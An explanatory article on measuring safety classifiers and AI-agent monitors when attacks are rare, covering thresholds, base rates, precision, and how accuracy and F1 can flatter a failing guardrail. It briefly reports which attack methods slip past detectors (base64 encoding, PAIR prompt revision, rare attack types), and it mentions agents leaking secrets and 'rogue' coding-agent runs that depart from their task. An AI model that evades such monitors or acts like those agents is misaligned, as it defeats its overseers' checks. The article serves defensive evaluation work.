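# Reporting the operating point of safety classifiers when attacks are rare

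## Scores, thresholds and rare attacks

A safety classifier, or guardrail, is a model or a set of rules that screens an AI system's inputs or outputs for signs of harm or attack. Developers of large language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, run these classifiers alongside the main model because training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not stop every attempt to get around the refusals. Some of those attempts are jailbreaks, which are prompts that a user writes to defeat the safety training. Others are prompt injections, which are pieces of text meant to override an application's instructions, often placed inside a web page or document that the system reads. Both are usually a tiny share of traffic, which makes a classifier hard to judge, because it can miss nearly every attack and still label nearly all traffic correctly.

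*SoK*, a survey of jailbreak guardrails (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), defines a guardrail as a check with two possible results, allow and block. The check may read the prompt before the main model does, the model's internal state while it works, or the finished response. If the result is "block", a stock refusal replaces the response.

### From score to decision

Many guardrails first compute a score, then compare it with a threshold to get a yes-or-no answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It is a probe, a small model that reads the values Gemini computes internally as it processes a prompt and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The threshold is a separate choice. If the score exceeds it, the service can intervene instead of letting Gemini continue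 its answer.

A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of an attack. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained the same prompt-injection detector from five different random seeds and chose each version's threshold by the same rule on validation data. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. An operator who reports only that it flags at 0.9 therefore tells outsiders almost nothing. They need to know how many attacks and how many harmless items score above the threshold.

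Take an invented service that screens 10,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. The base rate, meaning the share of all screened items that are attacks, is 1 in 10,000. A single classifier scores every request. At a loose threshold it flags 900 of the attacks, along with 1% of the benign requests:

| Loose threshold | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
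| Benign requests | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |
| All requests | 100,890 | 9,899,110 | 10,000,000 |

Every request falls into one of the four inner cells. A flagged attack is a true positive, and an attack that passes is a false negative, or miss. A flagged benign request is a false positive, or false alarm, and a benign request that passes is a true negative.

Most measures used in classifier testing are ratios between these cells, and they differ mainly in their denominators. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the classifier flags, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%, and corresponds to what Wang and colleagues call the Pass Guardrail Rate. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that the classifier flags, here 1%. Each of these rates uses only one row of the table, so adding more benign traffic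 of the same kind doesn't change them. Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks. It uses both rows of the "Flagged" column, so it changes with the base rate even when the classifier and threshold stay the same.

Now suppose the operator raises the threshold and changes nothing else:

| Strict threshold | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
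| Benign requests | 100 | 9,998,900 | 9,999,000 |
| All requests | 150 | 9,999,850 | 10,000,000 |

Recall has dropped to 5%, and the FPR to about 0.001%. A classifier's operating point is its recall and FPR at one threshold on stated data. The service's one classifier therefore has two operating points, and the people affected by its decisions would see very different behavior at each.

A classifier orders requests from least to most suspicious, and the threshold determines which ones are flagged. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall and FPR each rise or stay the same, and moving the threshold to improve one risks worsening the other. To improve both, a developer needs a classifier that orders the requests better. Even an excellent ordering is of little use if the operator sets the threshold in the wrong place. Some guardrails have no adjustable threshold. The prompted language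 models that Kramár and colleagues tested as classifiers return a verdict without a score, so the operator has only one operating point for each prompt and model.

The two tables differ widely, and real detectors behave in much the same way. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) had one AI agent press another for a secret for up to 20 rounds, and trained a probe to predict, before each of the second agent's outputs, whether that output would leak the secret. At a threshold that flagged 5% of calls in harmless control runs, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls (82%) in the test episodes. It also flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes where the agent never leaked the secret. A stricter threshold on the same probe cut those false alarms to 0.1% of calls, but recall fell to 21%. Raghav chose the stricter threshold using the test episodes themselves, so these numbers illustrate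 the trade-off but don't predict results in another deployment.

### What a flag sets off

Whether 99,990 false alarms a day is tolerable depends on what happens to each flagged request. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, notes that an alarm may stop the agent, escalate the request or call in a human. A service that answers requests can similarly block the request, pass it to a second, more expensive classifier, or send it to a human reviewer.

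Blocking is the harshest response to a flagged input. Shire and Kim point out that when a model itself declines a request, the user can sometimes rephrase and get an answer, whereas a block at the gateway is final for that input because the model never sees it. A false alarm therefore denies an answer to someone with a legitimate question. At the loose threshold, the invented service would wrongly block 99,990 inputs a day.

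Experience at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suggests that operators balk well before that. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that an earlier version of the company's jailbreak defence refused 0.38% of production traffic, and that this rate, together with the computing cost, limited the prospects for deploying it. On ten million requests, 0.38% is 38,000 refusals. Their newer system refused 0.05%, which would be 5,000. (These are shares of all traffic, attacks included, but when attacks are this rare the difference from the FPR is slight.)

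Human review takes up staff time instead of inconveniencing the user. In OpenAI's work against child sexual exploitation, experts review material only when a classifier has flagged potential abuse, so they do not see anything the classifier passes. Staff may also be able to intervene directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of the company's models, describes internal monitoring that pages staff who can halt the model's work. In other arrangements, the score only sets the order of the review queue. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, lists a Google tool that rates images and videos by how urgently they need review. Ranking still produces a threshold, because reviewers run out of hours at some point in the queue, and the score at which they stop is the threshold for that day.

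A false alarm does the least harm when the flag goes to a second classifier, because it only uses some extra computing. In the newer Anthropic system, a probe that needs little computing scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this over a month of real traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where the classifiers scored the traffic without acting on it. Scaled to ten million requests, the first stage would escalate 550,000 and the system as a whole would refuse 5,000. The first stage can flag this many requests because escalating a request does not mean refusing it. However, an attack that the probe scores too low never reaches the larger classifier.

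Kramár and colleagues arrange their cascade differently, with two thresholds on one probe. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and only the uncertain ones in between go to a language model to classify. Consulting the language model on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than using the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

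The second stage is cheap only compared with a human reviewer. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of two-stage screening for attacks on web services, puts the cost of running a fast commercial model over ten million requests a day at about $93,000 a year. If that model escalates 1% of benign traffic, the second stage costs more than the first once each examination costs more than 100 first-stage calls, or roughly $0.003. A slower model might cost less than that per examination, but a human reviewer could not.

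There is a sensible case for the strict threshold. Suppose each flag on the invented service goes to a person who needs one minute to judge it. The loose threshold produces about 1,680 hours of work a day, enough for 210 people on eight-hour shifts with no breaks, while the strict threshold produces two and a half hours. If flags block requests instead, the loose threshold turns away nearly 100,000 legitimate requests a day and the strict one turns away 100. False alarms are also easier to notice than missed attacks, because blocked customers complain and review queues grow, while a missed attack leaves no entry in the log of flags. An operator who uses the strict threshold and watches only that log will see few flags and no sign that 950 of the day's 1,000 attacks got through. If the operator instead used the loose threshold to feed a second classifier, the 1% of benign traffic it flags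 would be a light load compared with Anthropic's 5.5%.

### Messages, conversations and people

The tables count requests and would look different if they counted conversations or users, so a rate is hard to interpret without its unit. Wang and colleagues distinguish guardrails that examine single words or word fragments from those that examine whole prompts or responses, and from those that examine entire conversations.

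A classifier can detect more when it reads more context. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary alone but worrying alongside something the user wrote earlier, sometimes in a separate conversation. A detector of the kind Shire and Kim tested cannot make that connection because it reads each input separately and keeps no memory of earlier ones. Even reading a reply together with its prompt seems to help. Anthropic's older defence checked prompts and replies separately, and paid testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in it over 695,000 queries. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a classifier that judged each reply together with its prompt, testers found 2 in 226,000. That is about half the rate, although it is based on only two vulnerabilities.

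Changing the unit also changes the base rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These users are people in distress, not attackers, but the arithmetic of rare events is the same, and the per-message figure happens to equal the base rate of the invented service. The per-user figure is seven times higher because a user counts if any of their messages that week shows the signs.

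False alarms pile up in the same way. If a harmless conversation gives the classifier *n* chances to raise an alarm, each with false positive rate *p*, and the chances are independent, then the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Gao works this out for a rate of 5% per item:

| Chances per conversation or task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probability of at least one false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

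Independence is a strong assumption. Gao shows that without it, the probability of at least one false alarm in a conversation can lie anywhere from *p* to *n* times *p* (or 1, if that is smaller), so the rate per message does not determine the rate per conversation. In Raghav's data, the episodes in which the agent never leaked had a median of 23 scored calls. Independent alarms at a rate of 5% per call would have hit about 69% of these episodes, but the observed share was 59%, because alarms clustered in the same episodes. Even so, a rule that halted the agent at its first alarm would have stopped most of them. When Raghav chose a threshold strict enough to halt only about one in twenty episodes without a leak, the probe caught 10 of the 38 leaking episodes by the time of the leak. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by defining false alarms per sequence, so that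 a safe sequence counts as a false alarm if any step triggers the monitor.

If false alarms were independent, a customer of the invented service who sends 20 harmless requests in a day would have an 18% chance of triggering at least one at the loose threshold and about a 0.02% chance at the strict threshold.

Attackers also make repeated attempts. The 1,000 daily attacks might be a thousand people trying once or one person trying a thousand times, and the tables don't show which. OpenAI tests repeated jailbreaks on the model without its production safeguards, and counts a defence against *n* attempts as successful only if all *n* attempts fail. By that standard, a recall of 90% is much less reassuring. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets past the classifier is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Real attempts are not independent, and the dependence may favour the attacker,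 who can learn from each block and reuse whatever works.

Repetition can also work against the attacker if a flag does more than stop one request, for example by closing the account. In that case, nine attackers in ten would lose their accounts on the first try at the loose threshold. At the strict threshold, with its 5% recall, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of being flagged at least once, but on average 19 attempts would get through before the first flag.

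## How the base rate determines precision

At the loose threshold, the invented service flags 100,890 requests a day, of which 900 are attacks, so its precision is 0.9%. At the strict threshold, it flags 150 requests, of which 50 are attacks, so its precision is 33%. Both precision figures would change if attacks became more or less common, and a short formula shows by how much.

### Precision in odds form

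Two groups of requests end up flagged. Flagged attacks make up a share of all traffic equal to the base rate times recall. False alarms make up a share equal to one minus the base rate, times the FPR. Bayes' rule, the standard result for reversing a conditional probability, gives precision as the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × FPR)

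The relationship is easier to see in odds, which here means the number of true alarms for each false one. Dividing the first share by the second gives:

precision / (1 − precision) = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [recall / FPR]

The odds that a flag is right equal the odds that a random request is an attack, multiplied by the ratio of recall to FPR. Statisticians call this ratio the positive likelihood ratio. At the invented service, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999. The loose threshold has a ratio of 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, which raises the odds to about 1 to 111. The strict threshold has a ratio of about 5,000, which raises them to about 1 to 2. The strict threshold still misses 95% of the attacks, because the ratio can be high even when recall is very low.

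An operator who wants a certain precision can turn the formula around to find the highest FPR that allows it:

highest FPR = recall × [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − target precision) / target precision]

With 90% recall and one attack in 10,000 requests, the limits are severe:

| Target precision | Highest FPR | False alarms per day |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.081% | 8,100 |
| 50% | 0.009% | 900 |
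| 90% | 0.001% | 100 |

Better recall does little to reduce the need for a low false positive rate (FPR). Raising recall from 90% to 100% improves the odds that a flagged input is an attack by a factor of 1.11, while cutting the FPR from 1% to 0.01% improves them by a factor of 100.

### Axelsson's argument about security alarms

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms, more than missed break-ins, limit what intrusion detection systems, which search a network's logs for signs of a break-in, can do. The base-rate fallacy is judging evidence without considering how common the thing it indicates is. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that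 affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), uses an imaginary installation with a few tens of workstations as its example. The computers write about 1,000,000 audit records a day. There are two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in ten records on average, a figure Axelsson took from an earlier study of break-ins. That makes 20 suspicious records in a million, or a base rate of 1 in 50,000. The site has one security officer, who probably has other duties and can respond to only a few alarms, especially if about half of them are false.

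By the odds formula, if the system detects every intrusion and has an FPR of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are genuine. With a more realistic recall of 70%, precision is 58%. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson treats ten records as one event, so that FPR produces 100 false alarms a day alongside at most two real ones. One person might just manage to check them, but Axelsson expected that at that rate "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He concluded that a useful system needs an FPR below 1 in 100,000 events. Several of the detectors whose published results he reviewed had FPRs ten to a thousand times higher than that, though a few came close.

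The arithmetic is correct, so any weakness in the argument lies in its premises. Axelsson called his probabilities subjective and admitted that treating ten records as one event avoided the harder question of how much data a detector must examine before one can say it has missed an intrusion. He also had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most people would stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms were false.

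More recent evidence supports the worry about staff but suggests they react differently. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, cite a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. Analysts faced with so many false alarms tend to narrow the detection rule by adding an exclusion for whatever harmless activity keeps triggering it. In nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of detection rules, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that maintainers had added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrawn them 304 times. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. Many are also easy to exploit. An ordinary program could satisfy 64.1% of those that refer to a file path just by choosing the right filename. Low precision therefore leads to low recall over time. These are handwritten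 rules for computer logs, but the operator of a scored classifier can also accept lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms by raising the threshold.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. The odds formula suggests why waiting can help. A second flag on the same user multiplies the odds again, unless the same harmless habit set off both.

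### Two calculations from 2026

Research on guardrails now includes similar calculations. Shire and Kim fine-tuned two small language models, DeBERTa-v3 and DistilBERT, to detect prompt injections, and worked out what precision each would have as attacks became rarer. The ratios of recall to FPR in this table follow from their precision figures:

| Benign to attack | DeBERTa-v3 precision | Implied ratio | DistilBERT precision | Implied ratio |
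|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90:10 | 0.893 | 75 | 0.813 | 39 |
| 99:1 | 0.431 | 75 | 0.284 | 39 |
| 999:1 | 0.070 | 75 | 0.038 | 39 |

Each detector's precision values in the column can be reproduced from the ratio of its true positive rate to its FPR. DeBERTa-v3's precision falls from about 90% to below 10% only because the share of attacks in the traffic changes. Since both detectors catch nearly all the attacks in the ordinary test data, the ratios imply FPRs of about 1.3% and 2.6%. At the invented service's base rate of 1 in 10,000, their precision would be about 0.7% and 0.4%. A reader can convert any published precision to another base rate in the same way, provided the developer also states the mix of attacks and benign items in the test.

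The ratio holds only for benign traffic like that in the test. The DeBERTa-v3 detector flagged 31% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections, which would cut its ratio to about 3. Shire and Kim chose those prompts to provoke false alarms and warn against treating the result as a forecast for a deployed system.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) makes a similar calculation for monitors that watch AI coding agents. Its benchmark consists of agent runs, some of which are "rogue", meaning the agent departs from its authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm. One monitor, which prompts the language model GPT-4.1-mini to judge each step, flagged 95.4% of 108 rogue runs and 5.6% of 108 clean ones. If 8.1% of runs are rogue, its precision is 60%. A monitor built from 847 text patterns flagged 86.1% of the rogue runs but also 77.8% of the clean ones. Its precision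 at the same base rate is 8.9%, compared with 8.1% for picking runs at random.

The 60% depends heavily on the base rate in the test set, where 639 of 7,935 runs are rogue. Felicia and colleagues call this rate realistic, even conservative, partly because benchmarks such as AgentHarm report higher failure rates. But failure rates on a benchmark designed to measure harmful behavior don't measure how often that behavior occurs in ordinary use. They also say they generated their runs artificially partly because real rogue events are too rare in production for statistical evaluation, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of one run in twelve. The language-model judge has a ratio of about 17. If one run in 1,000 were rogue, its precision would be about 1.7%, or about 59 false alarms for each rogue run it catches.

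Its FPR is also uncertain, because the 5.6% figure comes from only six false alarms in 108 runs. The 95% confidence interval is about 2.6% to 11.6%, so even at the 8.1% base rate, precision could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 77%. On a larger set of paired runs, the same judge flagged 36.4% of clean runs and caught only 62% of rogue ones, which would put precision at 13% at the same base rate. Felicia and colleagues consider the clean runs in that set artificially hard for the judge, and prefer the smaller set because its scenarios weren't used to develop the monitors.

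### Estimating the base rate

These calculations take the base rate as given, but an operator has to estimate it, and counting flags can give a poor estimate. On the invented service's one day of traffic, the true share of attacks is 0.01%. Counting flags would put it at 1% with the loose threshold, about 100 times too high, and at 0.0015% with the strict one, almost seven times too low.

Epidemiologists have a correction for this, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models that act as judges. In the terms used here:

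base rate = (share flagged − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

At the loose threshold this gives (0.010089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.0001, which is exactly right, but only because the example supplies the exact FPR. If the operator believed the FPR was 0.99% instead of 1%, the estimate would double, and at 1.01% the estimated number of attacks would be negative. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, avoids the correction for this reason when only about one report in a thousand is a case. It applies the formula only to reports that have passed a first filter, about 78% of which are genuine cases.

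Even where the condition is more common, checking flags by hand can change the estimate a great deal. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied a language model to 2,977 UK police incident logs, and the model flagged 12.8% of them for signs of substance misuse. Correction based on human review lowered the estimate to 5.0%. Missed cases are harder to correct for than excess flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge of AI agents that reported no defects in one deployment. No formula can recover the true rate from a count of zero, so people have to examine some of the items that the judge passed.

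A random audit serves that purpose because every item has a known chance of selection, whether or not the classifier flagged it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily audit at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, that estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. Simple random sampling would waste most of the effort on harmless images, so the system favours items with many views and high risk scores. It then weights each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so the extra risky items don't inflate the estimate. The risk scores affect only which items enter the sample. A language model labels the items using a written policy, and people check a random portion of the labels. Violating items were 6 to 11 times more common in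 the sample than they were with sampling by views alone.

Audits that sample requests at random need very large samples when attacks are rare. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 requests has a 37% chance of containing no attacks. By the approximation that Dobi and colleagues give for sampling error, estimating the attack rate to within 20% of its true value would take about 960,000 labels.

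The auditor faces the base-rate problem too. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of content breaks a policy, a labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items produces about as many false detections as true ones. If attacks were 1 in 10,000, the same labeller would make them look about eleven times as common as they are. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts mainly to avoid false positives. False negatives are a greater concern for jailbreaks than for images, because a well-disguised request may fool both the auditor and the classifier. The audit then undercounts attacks and overstates recall.

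Even a good estimate of the base rate applies only to one product, one kind of harm and one period. Dobi and colleagues break their results down by country, by the age of the content and by where on the site people saw it, and the base rate differs between policy areas. They attribute many day-to-day movements in their estimates to shifts in topics or to labelling quality. Attacks add a further difficulty because someone chooses when to launch them. If attacks on the invented service rose tenfold for a day, precision at the loose threshold would climb from 0.9% to 8.3%, so the review team's queue would look better even though the service was under heavier attack.

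The uncertainty matters more at the strict threshold than at the loose one. If the service's estimate of 1 in 10,000 could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, precision at the loose threshold would lie between 0.09% and 8.3%, so most flags would be false across the whole range. At the strict threshold, it would lie between 5% and 83%, and the operator could not tell whether most flags were correct.

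### When a flag only triggers a second check

Within limits, the odds formula supports the objection that low precision does little harm if a flag merely sends the request to another, more thorough classifier. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI-driven security testing, shows that when two stages make independent errors, their ratios of recall to FPR multiply. Suppose the invented service sends everything it flags at the loose threshold to a second classifier that also has 90% recall and a 1% FPR. The second stage would also flag 810 of the 900 attacks but only about 1,000 of the 99,990 false alarms. Precision would rise from 0.9% to 45%, while recall would fall from 90% to 81%.

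So an operator can reasonably ignore precision at the first stage. Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold of one two-stage system low enough to flag the vast majority of their known attack examples, and accepted that about 10% of all traffic would go to the second stage. Precision at the final stage does matter to users. The group's later system escalated 5.5% of traffic and refused 0.05%. If that traffic had the invented service's base rate, at most one in 550 escalated requests would be an attack, which would be acceptable. But at most one in five refused requests would be an attack, and the rest would be legitimate.

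Multiplying the ratios also requires the stages' errors to be independent, and that independence is easy to lose. *Agentic Security* points out that two differently prompted copies of one model tend to fail on the same inputs. If the second copy repeats every mistake of the first, its ratio falls to 1 and it adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues have some evidence that their stages differ more than that. Their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. However, they measured this on jailbreak attempts, which doesn't show whether the two stages raise false alarms on the same harmless requests, and precision depends mostly on that overlap.

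The objection also depends on the first stage never acting alone. Felicia and colleagues tested a combined monitor in which the 847 text patterns decided the high-confidence cases and only uncertain steps went to the language-model judge. It flagged 44.4% of clean runs and caught 75.9% of rogue ones, which is worse on both counts than using the judge for everything. Kramár and colleagues likewise skip the second check for prompts that score above their upper threshold. No later stage removes the false alarms for those prompts, so the probe's own ratio has to be high enough for the base rate.

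## How accuracy, precision and F1 can rate a failing guardrail highly

Recall, the false positive rate and precision each describe part of a classifier's behavior, but developers who compare many guardrails usually want a single number, most often accuracy or F1. At its strict threshold, the invented service misses 95% of attacks, but its accuracy or F1 can still be close to perfect, depending on what the test set contains and how the tester averages the results.

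### Accuracy and precision

Accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier labels correctly:

accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) / all items

On the invented service's traffic, accuracy rises as the number of attacks caught falls:

| Policy | Attacks caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Loose threshold | 900 | 99,990 | 98.9991% |
| Strict threshold | 50 | 100 | 99.9895% |
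| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 99.9900% |

Because attacks are one request in 10,000, catching all of them would raise accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, and each false alarm lowers it. A classifier's accuracy exceeds that of flagging nothing by (true positives − false positives) / all items, so it is more accurate only if more than half of its flags are correct. The strict threshold has a precision of 33%, so it is less accurate than flagging nothing. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns that many correct negatives can keep accuracy high while a predictor misses much of the risk. *BanglaShield* (2026), which tests classifiers on Bangla prompts, addresses this by reporting the share of unsafe prompts let through alongside accuracy.

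Precision misleads in a different way, because its formula leaves out missed attacks. On real traffic it already favours the strict threshold. On a balanced test of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign requests, the loose threshold would flag about 10 benign requests, for a precision of 98.9%. The strict threshold would catch only 50 of the attacks, but it flags one benign request in 100,000, so in about 99 such tests out of 100 it would raise no false alarms and score 100%. Real classifiers can behave this way too. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), one model reached 72.3% precision on a hate-speech test set while catching 6.1% of the hateful posts.

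### F1 and the threshold in use

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which reduces to a formula in counts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + misses)

*A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) traces F1 to a 1979 textbook on information retrieval. Someone searching a large collection wants the relevant documents and doesn't care how many irrelevant ones the system correctly left out, so the formula omits true negatives. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the smaller of the two, so high precision can't make up for very low recall. The hate-speech model above has an F1 of 0.11. On the balanced test, the strict threshold gives an F1 of 0.095 despite near-perfect precision.

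The loose threshold scores 0.94 on the same test. Suppose the developer publishes that score, then finds that the loose threshold blocks too many customers and ships the product at the strict one. The published score now describes an operating point that the product doesn't use. Readers can't tell unless the developer states the product's threshold, because an outside laboratory that repeated the test at the loose threshold would get 0.94 again.

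Even when F1 is measured on real traffic at the real threshold, it can be higher for a threshold that catches fewer attacks. The loose threshold catches 900 attacks and scores 0.018, while the strict one catches 50 and scores 0.087, almost five times higher. Both scores are low, so F1 does reveal a problem that accuracy hides.

The denominator in the F1 formula equals the number of flags plus the number of attacks, so extra flags raise F1 only if the share of attacks among them exceeds half the current F1. At the strict threshold, half of F1 is 4.3%, which allows at most 22 false alarms for each further attack caught. Moving to the loose threshold adds 850 attacks and 99,890 false alarms, or about 118 for each attack, so F1 falls. On the balanced test, at the loose threshold, the limit is about 1.1 false alarms for each further attack. A developer who tunes a guardrail to maximize F1 is therefore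 weighing missed attacks against false alarms at a rate that depends on the mix of items in the test.

Christen and colleagues raise a similar objection by rewriting F1 as a weighted average of precision and recall. The weights depend on the classifier's own results, and Christen and colleagues compare such a measure to an elastic ruler. For the invented service's traffic, recall gets 87% of the weight at the strict threshold and 1% at the loose one.

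### Averaging over the two classes

All the F1 scores so far treat attacks as the positive class, the one the classifier is supposed to find. A developer could equally choose safe requests. At the strict threshold on real traffic, the F1 for safe requests is 0.99995, because the classifier passes almost all of them and almost everything it passes is safe.

Many evaluations compute F1 for each class and average the two scores. Macro F1 weights the classes equally, which gives (0.087 + 0.99995) / 2, or about 0.54, at the strict threshold. A guardrail that flags nothing would score 0.50. Class-weighted F1 weights each class by its share of the test items, so attacks get one ten-thousandth of the weight. By this measure, the strict threshold and flagging nothing both score 0.9999 after rounding, and the loose threshold scores 0.995.

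Researchers often choose weighted F1 because their data are unbalanced. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026), a study of attacks on a protocol that connects AI models to outside tools, points out that a model can achieve high accuracy by always predicting the majority class. It then uses weighted averaging because of the imbalance, although weighted F1 has the same weakness. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) argues that weighted F1 measures something similar to accuracy and asks why anyone would prefer it. He also proves that weighted F1 is not monotonic, meaning that an additional correct prediction can lower the score.

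In *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?*, Moczkodan and Ragab (2026) trained nine kinds of model to sort sequences of network connections into benign traffic and a dozen types of attack. Benign sequences made up 88.5% of the data. Weighted F1 was near 1.0 for almost every model, but no model could detect infiltration attacks, which had only four training examples. The best macro F1 among them was 0.776. Moczkodan and Ragab report the weighted score but don't rely on it.

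Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, make weighted F1 their primary metric because benign queries are more frequent in practice and blocking too many of them can ruin a product. They work for Enkrypt AI, which makes one of the guardrails they compare. Their concern about overblocking is sound, but the FPR measures it directly and doesn't hide missed attacks. Their results are informative mainly because they score each test collection separately. Microsoft's Azure filter scored 0.010 on SAGE, a collection of harmful requests, but 1.000 on three collections of mostly everyday or harmless-but-suspicious prompts. A filter that flagged nothing would also score 1.000 if every prompt were harmless.

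How much weighted F1 overrates a guardrail depends on the test's mix of attacks and benign prompts. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses weighted F1 "to address class imbalance" on a test with more than 1,400 jailbreaks and 1,000 benign prompts. OpenAI's moderation service detected 39.6% of the jailbreaks against one target model and scored 0.613. PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, detected 53.5% and scored 0.716. Those scores are high for products that miss around half of the attacks, but attacks are the larger class in this test, so the weighting only partly masks the misses.

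Opitz describes two formulas that are both called "macro F1". One averages the F1 scores of the classes, and the other takes the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. Their results can differ by as much as 0.5. At the strict threshold, the gap is modest, at 0.54 against 0.59.

### Tests made mostly of attacks

A guardrail can also fail by flagging everything, and F1 can reward that too. Its recall is then 1 and its precision equals the share of attacks in the test, which gives

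F1 of flagging everything = 2 × share of attacks / (1 + share of attacks)

A guardrail that flags every item has an F1 score of 0.95 if 90% of the test items are attacks, 0.67 on a balanced test, and 0.0002 on the invented service's traffic.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models whether recorded runs of AI agents are unsafe. Of its 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe, so answering "unsafe" every time gives an F1 of 0.690. That is a higher score than five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could tell safe runs from unsafe ones to some degree.

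A fixed grading scale makes the problem worse. Garak, a tool that tests language models for weaknesses, sorts its detectors into tiers by F1 in its *Detector Quality Metrics* documentation and rates any score above 0.8 "Excellent". A detector that flagged everything would earn that rating whenever more than two-thirds of the test items were real failures. The documentation does define precision and recall and give confidence intervals for F1, so a careful reader could spot such a detector.

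In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call F1 "a reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness" and use it to rank 18 guardrails. Of their 1,993 prompts, 57% are unsafe, so a guardrail that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of about 0.73. Six of the 18 guardrails scored lower.

### Easy attacks and hard ones

A guardrail can score highly on a test that pools different kinds of attack, even if it is nearly useless against one of them. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 attacks in the balanced test copy well-known jailbreak templates, and the other 100 use a method that was rare in the classifier's training data. The classifier catches 895 of the copies and 5 of the others. Recall is 90% and F1 is 0.94, the same as before, but the classifier misses 95% of the attacks that use the rare method. If attackers discover this and switch to that method, the classifier will miss 95% of attacks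 in use.

Chang and colleagues' results by attack type show a similar pattern. PromptGuard detected every prompt built on two familiar role-play templates, but none that hid the request in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, and none from a group that combined several techniques. Its pooled detection rate of 53.5% therefore depends on how many prompts of each type the testers included. GuardrailAgent, which Chang and colleagues propose, performed more evenly across attack types, with a pooled rate of about 94%. Still, it missed roughly a quarter to a third of the attacks from PAIR, a method in which one language model keeps revising a prompt until another complies.

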